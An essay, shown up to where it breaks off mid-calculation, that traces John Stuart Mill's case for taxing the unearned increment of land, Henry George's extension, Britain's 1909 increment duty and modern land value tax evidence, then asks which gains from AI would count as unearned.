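# John Stuart Mill's unearned increment and windfall gains from AI

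## Mill's argument for taxing the future rise in land values

An unearned increment is a rise in the value or rent of an asset that comes from the general growth of society, without effort, spending or risk on the owner's part. The usual example is a field at the edge of a growing town. When the town reaches the field, builders offer many times what a farmer would have paid, though the owner has done nothing. The classic case for taxing such gains comes from the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, a textbook first published in 1848. Later land reformers, above all the American Henry George, extended the claim from future increases in rent to all rent. More recently, people have applied similar reasoning to the wealth that artificial intelligence creates for the owners of companies, chips, land and energy. Whether the reasoning carries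 over to AI depends on what Mill actually claimed, which was much narrower than the phrase "unearned increment" suggests.

### Rent

In everyday speech, rent is whatever a tenant pays, but economic rent is a payment to the owner of something above what is needed to keep it in use or bring it into being. Mill took the theory from David Ricardo, though he also credited Anderson, West and Malthus. In Book II of the *Principles*, he measures rent as the gap between what a piece of land yields and what the same capital would yield on the worst land in cultivation.

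Suppose two fields of equal size each cost a farmer £100 a year to work, including wages, seed and the ordinary profit on his capital. The good field yields 50 quarters of wheat (a quarter is eight bushels) and the poor one 40. At £2.50 a quarter, the poor field brings in £100, which covers its costs and leaves nothing for a landlord. The good field brings in £125, and because farmers compete for it, its landlord can charge the extra £25 as rent. If the population then grows until wheat sells at £3, the poor field brings in £120 and the good one £150. Their rents rise to £20 and £50, though neither landlord has done anything, and a third field that was not worth ploughing before becomes worth ploughing. The price of wheat has risen by a fifth and the rent of the good field has doubled, which is why Mill could say that rent rises in a greater ratio than the price of produce.

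Mill counted what a tenant pays for barns and fences as interest on capital, because buildings wear out and have to be replaced. But he thought the return on money permanently sunk in the soil, as in drainage, follows the same rules as any other rent. His example was the Bedford Level, land that would have been worth almost nothing without the capital spent on it. Some rent, in the economist's sense, therefore comes from someone's spending, so a case for taxing the unearned part also needs an account of what counts as earning.

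### The argument in Book V

The chapter on taxation starts from the rule that taxes should demand an equal sacrifice from everyone, but in section 5 Mill allows an exception. He supposes that some kind of income keeps growing without any exertion or sacrifice by the class that receives it. The state could take all or part of that increase as it arose, he argues, without violating the principles on which private property rests. Mill holds that rent is an income of this kind, because a society that grows in wealth gives its landlords both a larger amount and a larger share of it. Landlords grow richer "in their sleep, without working, risking, or economizing". Mill does not restate the principles of property here, but this description suggests that they entitle people to keep what they gain by working, taking risks or saving. An increase gained in none of these ways falls outside that justification,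 so the state may use it for everyone before it becomes an "unearned appendage" to the riches of one class.

Mill proposed taxing the rise in land values "as it arises" because he thought that a tax on a gain nobody yet has takes nothing from anybody. That reasoning does not apply to a gain that an owner already holds or that a buyer has already paid for, and such gains cause most of the problems with the proposal.

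Mill also needs to show that the state has a better claim to the increase than the landlord, which does not follow from the landlord's not having earned it. In the *Principles* he argues this only briefly, saying that "circumstances" created the wealth and no landlord has a claim of justice to it, so society may as well have it. By 1871 he was using a stronger premise. In a pamphlet for a reform society, included in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V* (1967), he traced the increase to the labour and expenditure of the community at large. Two years later he told a London audience that it came from "your labour and outlay", in a speech included in his *Public and Parliamentary Speeches* (1988). This premise works better in a speech, but I doubt it could justify the tax by itself. A surgeon's fees also go up when a town grows rich, and Mill did not want a special tax on surgeons,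 so the argument still depends on the landlord's passivity.

The pamphlet's second argument, about incentives, seems stronger. Mill held that by far the best reason for private ownership of land is that it gives the strongest motive to make the soil productive. That reason supports leaving the owner whatever value he adds by his own work and spending, but not an increase to which he contributed nothing.

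Mill thought that whether society had waived its right to tax the rise in land values by failing to use it depended on the country. In several parts of the Continent, governments had always been free to raise or lower the land tax, so no buyer there could claim to have relied on a fixed rate. English buyers had a better case, since their land tax had not varied since the early eighteenth century. In 1871 Mill reckoned that the nominal English rate of four shillings in the pound had shrunk to a real rate of one shilling at most, and often to a fraction of a penny on new town property. He blamed the landowners' hold on Parliament. He still proposed to exempt from special tax every gain made up to the day Parliament adopted the principle.

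### The tax and its safeguards

Mill wanted to tax the rise in rents using a general measure. He thought it would be unjust to assess each estate separately, because no assessor could tell how much of an estate's increase came from society and how much from the owner's skill and money. Under his plan, the state would first value all the land in the country and exempt that present value from the tax. Once population and capital had grown, it would roughly estimate how much rent had risen across the country from general causes. The average price of farm produce would be one guide, though he suggests further on that a general rise in the price of land might be a safer one. The state would then impose a general land tax, set considerably below the estimate in case of miscalculation.

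The margin protects the average owner better than one whose rent rises less than average. If rents have risen by 20 per cent in general and the state takes the equivalent of 12 per cent, the owner of an estate in a declining district whose rent rose by 5 per cent would lose more than they had gained.

Mill dealt with this when he turned the idea into a political programme. The Land Tenure Reform Association, a pressure group he chaired, adopted its ten-point programme in July 1870 and published it the following March with an explanatory statement by him. Article IV called for a tax to capture the "Future Unearned Increase" of rent, or a large part of it, and let owners sell their land to the state at its market value on the day the legislature adopted the principle. In the statement, Mill added a register of each landlord's improvements and an exemption for any owner who could prove that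 his estate had not shared in the general rise. An owner who at first kept his land could still sell it to the state at any later date for the price first offered, plus compensation for substantial improvements. By 1873 Mill was also suggesting a fresh valuation every ten or twenty years and an allowance for any fall in the value of money.

These additions are sensible, but they bring back much of the estate-by-estate inquiry he had ruled out in the *Principles*. The owner, who knows most about his own improvements, now has to produce the evidence. The Spectator, a London weekly, commented on the 1873 meeting that the plan was "unassailable" in principle but unworkable in practice, because the state would either need enormously costly machinery to separate earned from unearned value or do great injustice to individuals. Mill had tried to answer this objection in his speech. He said that governments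 all over Europe valued land for taxation, that most of British India did so periodically, and that a just income tax was far harder to run. He was right that valuing land is routine, but separating out the owner's improvements is the expensive part, and on that he could say only that a fair law for tenants would require such a valuation anyway. Britain learned more about the cost from the land duties of 1909.

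The phrase "unearned increment" took shape during these years. The *Principles* has "unearned appendage" and the programme has "unearned increase". In March 1873 Mill spoke of "our doctrine of the unearned increment", but he also remarked that one now read of the unearned increment everywhere, and The Spectator put the words in quotation marks that same week. The term was therefore already in common use, and who used it first is uncertain.

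### Buyers who had already paid

People who buy land pay for its expected rise in value as well as its present rent. Mill recognised this in the objection to the tax that he attributed to landlords, that they had bought "a property increasing in value" and had paid a price to match. This is an example of capitalisation, in which an asset's present price reflects the income and taxes that buyers expect from it.

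Some arithmetic shows how much is at stake. A piece of land lets for £100 a year, the rate of interest is 5 per cent, and everyone expects the rent to grow by 2 per cent a year. The price is the sum of all future rents, each discounted at 5 per cent for every year of waiting (£100/1.05 + £102/1.05² + and so on), and the sum comes to

price = rent / (interest rate − growth rate) = £100 / (0.05 − 0.02) = £3,333.

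If nobody expected growth, the price would be £100/0.05, or £2,000. The buyer has therefore paid an extra £1,333, two-fifths of what he paid in total, for increases that have not happened yet. In the first year he gets £100 in rent, which is 3 per cent on his money, and the land rises by £67, which is another 2 per cent. He does nothing to produce the rise, but because he paid for it in advance, his total return is only the 5 per cent he could have had anywhere.

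Suppose Parliament now announces that it will take every future increase in rent. The owner still gets £100 a year for ever, but the land's value immediately falls by £1,333 to £2,000. If Parliament takes half of each increase instead, the value falls to £2,667. In both cases, whoever owns the land on the day of the announcement bears the loss.

Mill's answer was to guarantee landlords the present market price, because he held that it "includes the present value of all future expectations". In 1873 he offered them what they could have sold for "yesterday morning", before news of the tax could move the price. This is fair to landlords, but it limits the tax. If the land must stay worth £3,333 to its owner, the state cannot tax the expected growth of 2 per cent, because any tax on that growth would pull the price below £3,333. It can tax only unexpected growth. If it turned out that rents would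 rise by 3 per cent a year, the land would be worth £5,000, and the state could take up to £1,667 of that without breaking the guarantee. Read strictly, Mill's guarantee therefore turns a tax on the unearned increment into a tax on windfall gains, meaning gains beyond what was expected when the asset was bought or valued.

The right to sell to the state leads to the same result. An owner who faces a full tax on increases can keep his £100 a year, or he can sell to the state for £3,333 and earn £167 a year on it at 5 per cent. Any owner who does the sum will sell, and the state will have paid full price for a stream of rent. Mill thought the nation would still come out ahead, because a private person never pays as much for a remote profit as it is worth to the state, "which is immortal". He was partly right. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1850 that capital could be borrowed on good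 security at little more than 3 per cent. At exactly 3 per cent, the interest on £3,333 is £100, so the first year's rent would cover it and all later growth would be public gain. But that gain comes from borrowing at a low rate, so the state could earn it on any asset that yields 5 per cent, and the taxpayer would carry the risk that rents fall short of expectations.

Mill's guarantee can also be read more loosely. In one sentence he asks only that the tax should not push the market value of land below the original valuation. After ten years of growth at 2 per cent, our piece of land would fetch about £4,063, so the state could tax away £730 and leave the owner with the original £3,333. This would raise substantial revenue from growth that everyone had foreseen. But it would also leave the buyer with little more than 3 per cent a year on an investment he had priced to return 5 per cent,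 which is hard to reconcile with a promise to secure the value of all future expectations. Mill told his audience in 1873 that the nation would gain "the difference between the present and future value" of the land. He does not seem to have noticed that the present price already included most of that difference. Henry George later avoided the problem by rejecting the limit altogether.

The strict reading has the awkward consequence that the tax would spare inattentive landlords and fall on buyers with foresight. A rise that everybody foresees is already in the guaranteed price, so the owner keeps it, but a rise that only one shrewd buyer foresees is not, so the state may take it. The Spectator came close to this objection when it asked why the state should take the gain of a far-sighted purchaser who foresees a rise that perhaps nobody else does, and leave alone the speculator in cotton.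 Mill had a partial reply in a note about land in public hands, where he said that a state land department could exercise such foresight itself and could grant a long lease to anyone who spotted a better use for a site. This would require a lot of the department, and Mill said in the same year that he had a poor opinion of state management.

### Land and company shares

Two sections earlier in the same chapter, Mill attacked some reformers' proposal to tax only "realized property", which meant property outside a business run by its owner. This covered land, government bonds, mortgages and, he presumed, shares in joint-stock companies, so today it would include shares in an AI company. Mill called the proposal a "palpable violation of common honesty". He objected that it would exempt merchants and manufacturers while taxing the small holdings on which people unable to work depended. The tax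 would also be capitalised, meaning that it would lower the price of the property. If a share pays £5 a year and sells for £100, a special tax of 10 per cent cuts the income to £4.50 and the price to £90. The next buyer still earns 5 per cent on what he pays, so the whole tax falls on the person who held the share when it was introduced. Mill considered this equivalent to confiscating a tenth of the property.

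This is consistent with section 5. The list of realized property also includes land, so Mill was defending landlords here along with shareholders. He condemned a special charge on value that people already held. The passage doesn't rule out taxing shares at the same rate as everything else, and it leaves open whether the state might put a special tax on the *future* rise in the value of shares, as he wanted to do with land.

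In May 1871, Mill responded to people who asked why land should be singled out when all property rises in value with prosperity. He replied that other property goes up and down in value, and he challenged anyone to name an important kind, apart from land and what lies under it, that tends steadily upward while its owners do nothing. Capital even becomes less valuable as society advances, he argued, because the rate of interest falls. Land alone is strictly limited in quantity, so its supply cannot grow to meet demand.

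Mill's point about supply is good. When cotton mills earn high profits, people build more mills and the profits fall, but nobody can add land to central London. His point about interest is weaker than he made it sound. A falling rate means that new savings earn less, but it also raises the price of an existing claim to a fixed income. If the rate falls from 5 per cent to 3, the price of a bond that pays £3 a year rises from £60 to £100, and its owner gains £40 without doing anything.

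Land values did not rise reliably either. Mill conceded in 1873 that the rise in rents mattered little in a country like America, where anyone who wanted to farm could find unused land. In 1871 the Spectator had drawn a different conclusion, that with "boundless land in America" a change on this scale was scarcely worth an upheaval in England. From the late 1870s cheap American grain pulled English farm rents down, and they stayed down for about two decades while land values in the big towns kept rising. If Parliament had adopted the programme of 1871, owners of wheat land could have sold their fields to the state at the old valuation.

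## Henry George and the tax on the whole value of land

In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American journalist Henry George argued that the public should take the whole rent of land, including the rent that owners already received and had paid for when they bought the land. Mill had wanted to take only future increases in rent. George's book sold several million copies, and his British followers helped to bring in a land tax in 1910 that was closer to Mill's plan than to George's.

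### Why progress raises rent

George wanted to explain why poverty persisted in countries that were growing richer. He applied Ricardo's theory of rent to wages. Nobody will work for an employer for less than he could make on the best land still free. Suppose that free land yields one worker 40 bushels a year, while a better, privately owned field yields 50. The wage is 40 bushels and the field's owner keeps 10 as rent. If the population grows until the best free land yields only 30, the wage falls to 30 and the rent rises to 20.

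If an invention raises every yield by half, the good field gives 75 bushels and the free land 45, so the wage should rise to 45. George denied that this would last. Greater output increases the demand for land, he argued, and owners who expect prices to rise hold sites idle, so workers must move to land that used to yield 20 and now yields 30. The wage falls back to 30, the rent of the good field rises from 20 to 45, and its owner gains all 25 bushels that the invention added there.

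This failed as a prediction about wages. Real wages in the industrial countries rose several times over in the following century, which could not have happened if rent had absorbed every gain. The weaker claim, that growth raises the price of good locations, has held up much better. Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus*, cite an estimate that rising land prices account for 84 per cent of the rise in house prices between 1950 and 2012.

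### Why he claimed all of it

George's moral argument is that people own their labour and therefore what they produce with it, including buildings and machines, but nobody produced the land. He distinguishes the landlord from the surgeon in a growing town more clearly than Mill did, because the surgeon sells his own work and the landlord sells access to land that existed before him.

The argument applies to old rent as well as new. If the community creates the value of a site, it created last year's rent just as it will create next year's, so Mill's starting date has no moral importance. George also concluded that the state should not tax wages or the returns to capital. He thought rent was taken out of both, and proposed "to abolish all taxation save that upon land values".

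George wanted landowners to keep their titles and remain free to sell or bequeath their land. The state would raise its existing taxes on land and abolish all others, until it took nearly all the rent. Owners would keep a small percentage, which George expected to cost the state less than having officials let the land.

### The quarrel over compensation

George discussed Mill's plan in the chapter *Claim of Land Owners to Compensation*. He saw, as Mill had not, that a state which guarantees landowners the market price gains only the unexpected part of any rise. He granted that the plan would not make the distribution of wealth worse, but thought it would leave one class with its advantage for ever. The most he would say for it was that it "might be better than nothing".

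George thought that buying out the landlords would be worse still. For the land in the earlier example, which lets for £100 a year and sells for £3,333, taxpayers would pay £167 a year in interest, and the rent would take about 26 years to rise to that amount. It would take less time if the state could borrow at the low rate Mill hoped for.

George objected mainly on principle. Mill had written that the land of every country belongs to its people, but also that landowners have a right to the rent or to compensation for the land's saleable value. George asked why the people should pay for what was already theirs. Britain had compensated West Indian slaveholders, but the United States freed four million slaves and paid their owners nothing. He also appealed to the common law. If a court finds that land belongs to someone else, an innocent buyer loses it without compensation, along with any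 house he has built there. George was willing to let landowners keep their houses.

The legal comparison is weaker than it looks, because in the court case somebody else already had a better title when the buyer paid, and the buyer could have searched for it. Someone who bought an English field in 1870 had a title that Parliament and the courts recognised, so the state would be calling wrongful a title it had itself enforced. The loss would also fall arbitrarily. A landlord who sold the day before the reform would keep his money, while the buyer, who might have saved the price out of wages, would lose most of what he paid.

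George expected small owners to gain overall, because they would stop paying other taxes. Kumhof and colleagues summarise a compensation rule that Nicolaus Tideman, an economist sympathetic to George, based on this idea. The state would compensate people only for their net loss after the cuts in other taxes. It would pay nothing for inherited land and would deduct any gains the owner had made from earlier land sales. Most people would have no claim. The rule seems fairer than either Mill's guarantee or George's refusal, because it protects recent buyers without protecting the price of all land. However, it would require a record of each claimant's dealings in land.

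### Who bears the tax

Economists have largely accepted one part of George's case, which Adam Smith and Ricardo had made before him. A land value tax, meaning a recurring tax on the value of land without its improvements, falls on the landowner and not on the tenant, because land is a fixed factor, an input whose supply does not shrink under a tax. A landlord already charges as much as tenants will pay. The tax neither brings him more tenants nor removes competing sites, so if he raises the rent, tenants go elsewhere. He also owes the tax if he leaves the site empty. A tax on buildings, by contrast, makes some new houses unprofitable, so builders put up fewer of them and rents rise until tenants bear part of the tax.

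The result depends on how the state assesses the tax. The assessor has to value each site at its best use, whatever its current use, so that the owner cannot lower the bill by using the land badly. The bill must also stay below the rent. Rents may still go up if the government uses the revenue to cut income tax, because tenants with more to spend will bid more for good sites.

The owner at the time of the change bears the loss. Take a site that lets for £100 a year, with no growth expected and interest at 5 per cent. It sells for £100/0.05, or £2,000. The state then introduces a yearly tax of 3 per cent of the land's price. Buyers still want 5 per cent on their money, and the same £100 now has to cover the tax as well, so

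price = £100 / (0.05 + 0.03) = £1,250.

The tax comes to £37.50 a year. The next buyer keeps £62.50, a 5 per cent return on the £1,250 he paid, so he loses nothing. The person who owned the site when the tax came in loses £750, the present value of paying £37.50 a year for ever, as if the state had taken three-eighths of the land.

George's aim would need far higher rates. At 20 per cent, the land's price falls to £400 and the tax takes £80 of the £100 rent. At 95 per cent, the price falls to £100 and the tax takes £95. Kumhof and colleagues prefer to stop well short of this, because an owner whose land is worth almost nothing may abandon a site with a derelict building on it.

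### Britain's tax on increments

In the 1906 election just over half of Liberal candidates endorsed land taxation, and in April 1909 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, David Lloyd George, put several land duties into his budget. He expected them to raise only £500,000 of £14.2 million in new taxes. They mattered mainly for the valuation of all land that came with them, as Douglas (2011) explains in *The Lloyd George Land Taxes*. The House of Lords had blocked separate valuation bills for Scotland, but by custom it did not interfere with budgets. It blocked this one anyway, and the budget became law only after a general election.

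The Increment Value Duty took £1 of every complete £5 of the rise in a site's value since 30 April 1909. Under the Act's first part, *Duties on Land Values*, it fell due when an owner sold the land, let it for more than fourteen years or died. Like Mill's tax, it exempted all value up to the starting date and was meant to exclude improvements. But it measured the rise site by site, which Mill had at first thought unjust, and it gave owners no right to sell to the state. *The Origins of the British Fiscal Cadastre* (Grover and Grover, 2010) describes some other safeguards. Land worth no more than its value for farming was exempt, and every owner had an allowance of 10 per cent of the original site value. An owner could substitute a higher starting value if a sale or mortgage in the previous twenty years proved it, which helped some people who had bought before farmland fell in price.

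The government sent out 10.5 million forms asking owners about their property, and its valuers made about 7.75 million valuations. Landowners contested the Act in the courts, and in February 1914 a judgment invalidated the valuations of farmland. The war then interrupted the work.

The duty raised very little. Hansard (1914), the official record of Parliament, gives £31,000 for 1913–14, and Hansard (1919) gives a total of £426,913 by March 1919. In April 1920 the government put the receipts from this duty and two others, on undeveloped land and expiring leases, at £1,329,000, and estimated the cost of valuation and collection at £5,000,000 (Hansard, 1920). The comparison is a little unfair, because the receipts leave out a duty on mineral rights that had brought in £3 million, and the valuers also worked on death duties. Even so, a tax that raised less than half a million pounds in nine years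 cannot have justified a valuation on this scale.

Austen Chamberlain, the Conservative Chancellor in a coalition that Lloyd George now led, called the duties "unworkable" in their present form, and Parliament repealed them in 1920. By April 1923 the state had refunded £418,450 of Increment Value Duty (Hansard, 1923), nearly everything it had collected up to March 1919.

In *The failure of the land value tax* (2025), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, Watling also blames the duties for a fall in housebuilding, from 100,000 homes in 1909 to 61,000 in 1912. The duties probably did some damage, since they took part of builders' profits and lowered the value of the land builders borrowed against. But Watling also describes a long suburban building boom before 1905, followed by a sharp downturn, so the duties may not explain most of the fall.

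### Valuing land without its buildings

Watling's broader objection is that nobody can value land properly apart from what stands on it, because the market nearly always prices the two together. The British valuers had to work by subtraction. Grover and Grover reproduce the valuation of a store, office and stables at 9–11 High Street, Winchester. The valuer put the whole property at £9,205, then deducted £6,200 for the value the buildings added and £5 for a fixed charge, which left a site value of £3,000.

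A small error in valuing the buildings becomes a proportionally larger error in the value of the site, and a larger one still in the *rise* in that value. Suppose the Winchester site later became worth £3,600. After the allowance of £300, the taxable rise would be £300 and the duty £60. If the original valuer had got the buildings wrong by 5 per cent, or £310, the recorded site value could have been £3,310 or £2,690. The duty would then have been nothing at the higher value and £128 at the lower. With an annual tax of 3 per cent on the site's whole value, the same error would change a £90 bill by about £9. Valuation errors are therefore a much stronger objection to Mill's kind of tax than to George's.

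Supporters of land value taxation give a similar reply. Lars Doucet of the Center for Land Economics, which promotes the tax, argues in *Contra Watling on "The failure of the land value tax"* that broad accuracy and equal treatment of neighbouring sites matter more than precision. He recommends simple maps of land values that assessors revise every few years. *The Watling–Doucet Exchange*, a summary on a site that also promotes the tax, lists the places he cites, including the German colony of Tsingtao before 1914 and present-day South Korea, which values its land every year. These cases show that officials can produce usable land values, but not that a tax close to the full rent would survive politically. Watling points out that Taiwan exempts farmland and owner-occupied housing, its two main uses of land.

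### Current evidence

The largest recent estimate of the benefits of taxing land value comes from a model of the American economy by Kumhof and colleagues, including Michael Hudson and Charles Goodhart. They simulate raising the annual tax on land value from 0.55 to 5.55 per cent over twenty years and using the revenue to cut tax rates on income from capital by 28 percentage points and on wages by 10. Output ends up almost 15 per cent above trend. The gain in welfare is equivalent to 3.4 per cent more consumption, or 6.4 per cent on average when they model workers, capitalists and landlords as separate groups. A tax on all wealth that raised the same revenue would add only 6.9 per cent to output.

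The gains are simulated and come largely from cutting taxes that discourage work and investment. They also depend on land's share of non-financial assets, which is 51 per cent for the United States in the model. With a share of 40 per cent, the output gain falls to 13.4 per cent, which is still large. The same tax increase would also cut the price of land by 47 per cent, assuming a 5 per cent interest rate and constant rent. Kumhof and colleagues expect a considerably smaller fall because rents would rise in a richer economy, but owners would bear the first drop before most of that growth arrived.

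No country has tried a reform on this scale, and the laws now passing are much more modest. In April 2026 Virginia and Kentucky passed laws that let certain municipalities tax land at a higher rate than buildings. In *Does Georgism Work?*, Doucet (2026) looks back on five years of campaigning and counts these laws as a sign of momentum. He used to think advocates had to win the argument before they turned to the details of implementation, but he now believes the detailed work comes first and helps change opinion.

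Pennsylvania is the only other state that allows such split rates, according to *The Promise and Pitfalls of Land Value Taxes*, a November 2026 brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, an American research group. The brief attributes much of the recent interest to a wish for denser building, more than for revenue. It concludes that the tax can be progressive, but only with careful design and some trade-offs between groups of taxpayers. In a September 2026 podcast, *Land value tax*, Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies asked why governments use the tax so little when its textbook advantage is that it does not discourage people from working, investing or building.

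### Finding the best use of land

The economists Bryan Caplan and Zachary Gochenour object that some of what looks like the natural value of land is a reward for search. Somebody has to find the oil under a field, or notice that an old warehouse district would suit flats. If the state takes the whole rent, it takes that reward too, and people will search less.

Mill gave an early reply to this kind of objection when he suggested that the state could give a long lease to anyone who spotted a better use for land. Tideman has proposed something similar for minerals, a heavy tax combined with a public prize for whoever finds them. Prizes suit oil because officials can tell when someone has found it, but they would find it harder to identify who first thought of turning warehouses into flats.

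The tax may leave the finder of a better use some of the gain. Suppose a site would let for £100 in any known use, and its owner sees one that would bring £150. Until rivals notice, they still bid £100, so even a tax on the full assessed rent leaves him £50 a year. Once they notice, the assessment rises to £150 and his gain disappears. At the modest rate in the earlier example, 3 per cent of the price with interest at 5 per cent, the state takes only three-eighths of any increase, and he keeps the rest for good. The objection is therefore serious for George's tax but fairly mild for the taxes governments are likely to adopt.

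What the searcher finds also matters. A speculator who learns where a railway will run and buys the fields beside the station has not made the land more useful, and Kumhof and colleagues count discouraging such speculation as an advantage of a land tax. Someone who finds a better use for land has added to what it can produce, but an assessor sees the same rise in price in both cases.

Some landowners helped to create the demand for their own land. Grover and Grover give the example of the Bute estate, which built the docks at Cardiff. A solicitor who analysed the British Act in 1910 thought it allowed for this, because an owner could deduct the value that his works on one site had added to his land next door. An owner who only saw a site's potential and sold it to someone who built there could not use this deduction, because he had carried out no works himself.

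## Which gains from AI count as unearned

Under Mill's argument, the state may take a gain only if it meets four conditions. The owner must have done and risked nothing to get it. The gain must come from the general growth of society. The owner must not have already paid for it in the purchase price. Taxing it must not shrink the supply of the asset. Mill stated the first two conditions outright. The third follows from his guarantee to landowners, and the fourth from his point that land is limited in quantity. A gain on land in a growing town meets all four if nobody foresaw the growth, but most gains from AI meet only some of them.

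### Rent, quasi-rent and windfall

People use "rent" and "windfall" loosely for any large profit from AI, including profit that investors had to expect before they would invest. Suppose a firm spends $10 billion on a chip factory that brings in $4 billion a year in sales and costs $2 billion a year to run. Once the factory is built, the firm would keep it open for anything above its running costs, so the other $2 billion a year looks like economic rent. But if investors would not have funded the factory without expecting $1.5 billion a year, that part is a quasi-rent, a return that looks like rent after an investment has succeeded but was needed to induce it. If the state takes the quasi-rent, the firm will keep running this factory, but investors will not fund another.

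The remaining $0.5 billion is economic rent in the full sense. If the firm earns it because rivals cannot copy its designs, it is what *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) calls innovator rent, which is what innovators earn beyond the cost of innovating.

Now suppose an unexpected AI boom lifts sales to $7 billion. The extra $3 billion a year is a windfall gain. A windfall depends on what people expected, so the rising land rents that Mill's buyers had foreseen and paid for were economic rent but not a windfall.

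### Five owners

| Owner | Did and risked nothing? | Growth of society the cause? | Gain not already in the price? | Supply safe from a tax? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner beside a new data centre | Yes | Partly | Yes, if they bought before the news | Yes |
| Holder of a broad share fund | No work, some risk | Largely | Only the unexpected part | For past gains only |
| Chip maker with scarce capacity | No | Partly | Only the unexpected part | No |
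| Early investor in an AI laboratory | No | Partly | No, the price reflected the odds | Only if the state shares losses |
| Founder of the laboratory | No | Partly | There was no purchase price | Perhaps, for the largest fortunes |

The landowner comes closest to Mill's case. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The farmer next door pays none of this, yet the price of the farmer's fields may rise several times over if new power lines make them attractive to other developers. Mill's original tax would hardly touch this gain, because it measured the average rise in rents across the country, and the immediate cause here is one company's project. That seems to be a weakness in his measure more than a reason to think the farmer earned the gain, since the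 farmer contributed no more to the data centre than to the growth of the nation. The condition about price matters more, because if the fields were sold after the company announced its plans, the seller has most of the gain and the new owner has little.

Someone who bought a fund of the whole stock market in 2015 has also gained from AI without working for it. The cause is broad too, since AI raises profits in many industries. But the buyer saved the money and risked a loss, and some companies in the fund will lose business to AI. Someone who bought the same fund in 2026 paid a price that already reflected high expectations for AI, and gains only if the results exceed them. The state could tax the 2015 buyer's past gain without destroying any factory or software, but savers who expect similar taxes on their own gains have less reason to invest.

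The chip maker's gain does not meet the effort or supply tests for being unearned. The company designed the chips and paid for the capacity to make them, although it did not cause the surge in demand. In November 2026 demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet between the second and third quarters of that year Broadcom raised its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, by about 65 per cent. Landlords cannot respond to high rents by producing more land. High chip prices fund expansion and give companies a reason to expand, so a tax on those prices would probably prolong the shortage.

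An early investor may do little work, but most young companies fail, and the share price reflects that risk. An investor who gains from a success therefore paid for the chance of that gain when buying the shares.

The founder worked, and usually gave up a safe salary, but may still collect more economic rent than anyone else on the list. A person who would have started the company for the prospect of $100 million, and ends up with $10 billion, has received $9.9 billion more than was needed to get the work done. Mill's idea of earning does not settle such a case. He asked whether the owner had contributed, while the economist's definition of rent depends on whether a smaller payment would have been enough. The difference did not matter to Mill because a landlord fails both tests.

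### Extending the argument to capital

George exempted capital from his tax because people make it. The American economist Thorstein Veblen thought this distinction was too weak to justify the exemption. Veblen (1908), in *On the Nature of Capital*, accepted that community growth produces the unearned increment on land, and added that land is productive only because people have learned to use it. He then applied the argument to capital goods "with scarcely a change of phrase". A polished flint axe was among the most valuable equipment in Stone Age Denmark and is now a museum piece, because its value depended on what the community knew how to do. An inventor adds to the common stock of knowledge, but Veblen called this addition "trivial by comparison" with what the inventor took from it.

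Most economists ignored this, according to *Veblen And The New Growth Theory*, an article in the *Review of Social Economy*. They preferred the theory of John Bates Clark, in which capital earns what it adds to production. Veblen did not use his argument to justify a tax, and it has a gap if used that way. Like Mill's claim about the labour of the community, it would also cover a surgeon's fees. When knowledge is open to everyone, competition passes most of its value to customers. Veblen partly saw this. He wrote that while tools were cheap enough for an ordinary worker to acquire, one person's use of the common stock took nothing from anyone else. Owners gained an advantage only when production required equipment too large for most people to afford, because they could then decide who used the shared knowledge and on what terms. On this reading, his argument applies to a company that trains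 the most advanced AI models, if few others can afford to, and hardly at all to a shop that uses AI to answer its email.

In Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis, new technology affects inequality through two channels. The first is the surplus that innovators earn, which includes innovator rent. The second is changes in factor prices (wages and the returns to capital and land), which affect people who had no part in the invention.

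The second channel produces gains much like Mill's unearned increment. In an economy whose output is the square root of the product of its capital and labour, 100 units of capital and 100 workers produce 100, and competition gives workers and owners of capital 50 each. Adding one robot that does exactly what a worker does raises output to about 100.50, and the robot earns its owner about 0.50. Total human wages fall to about 49.75. The owners of the existing capital receive about 50.25 without having done anything, and they gain about as much as the workers lose.

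Korinek and Stiglitz prove this for any competitive economy in which doubling all inputs doubles output. If K is capital, H human labour and M machine labour, wages and returns to capital use up the whole output:

(H + M) × wage + K × return on capital = output.

A small addition to M raises output by exactly one wage, which goes to the new machine, so the higher return on existing capital must come from lower pay for existing labour. A transfer from capital owners back to workers would leave both groups where they started. A tax to fund this transfer would not discourage investment, provided the state could tell old capital, whose owners receive the unexpected gain, from new capital, which people still have to decide to build. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that this distinction is hard to make in practice.

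The gain to capital may not last, because people build more capital when its return rises. In the simplest long-run case, wages end up where they began. The result changes if production also depends on something nobody can reproduce, such as land or other natural resources. Demand for that resource then rises as machines multiply, real wages fall, and the resource's owners collect all the rents. This is close to Mill's reason for singling out land.

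Another argument for extending the idea is that the public helped create AI. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the innovations behind AI drew on a good deal of public support, so a few companies profit from knowledge that society paid for. Jay Chaudhary's essay *The New Commons* (Capita, 2025) adds that companies train AI on public data and run it on infrastructure partly supported by public money. But Chaudhary bases most of his case on a prediction that AI systems will increasingly improve themselves. He argues that wealth from machines that nobody fully directs cannot justly belong to one person or company, and compares this wealth to the oil money that Alaska shares with its residents.

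The prediction supports his argument less than he suggests. Someone has to pay for the computers on which the systems improve themselves, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Public research is a better basis for a claim, but governments published much of it for anyone to use, and they already get something back through ordinary taxes.

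Unlike Mill's community, the millions of people whose writing went into the training data did identifiable work, which seems to call for paying them rather than the public at large. But although their writing is indispensable as a whole, any one person's makes almost no difference to a model, so there is no obvious way to work out individual shares. That is a reasonable argument for a common payment, but it doesn't establish how large the payment should be or that the companies contributed nothing.

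### The reply from risk

Investors in AI can argue that their gains compensate them for risk. Suppose a $100 stake in a new laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of becoming worth $500 and otherwise becomes worthless. Its expected value is 0.2 × $500, or $100, so the investor breaks even on average. If the state then taxes gains at 50 per cent, a success yields a $400 profit and a $200 tax bill, leaving $300, while a failure still leaves nothing. The expected value falls to 0.2 × $300, or $60, so no sensible investor would pay $100 for the stake.

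The result changes if the state also refunds half of any loss. A failure then leaves the investor with $50, and the expected value is

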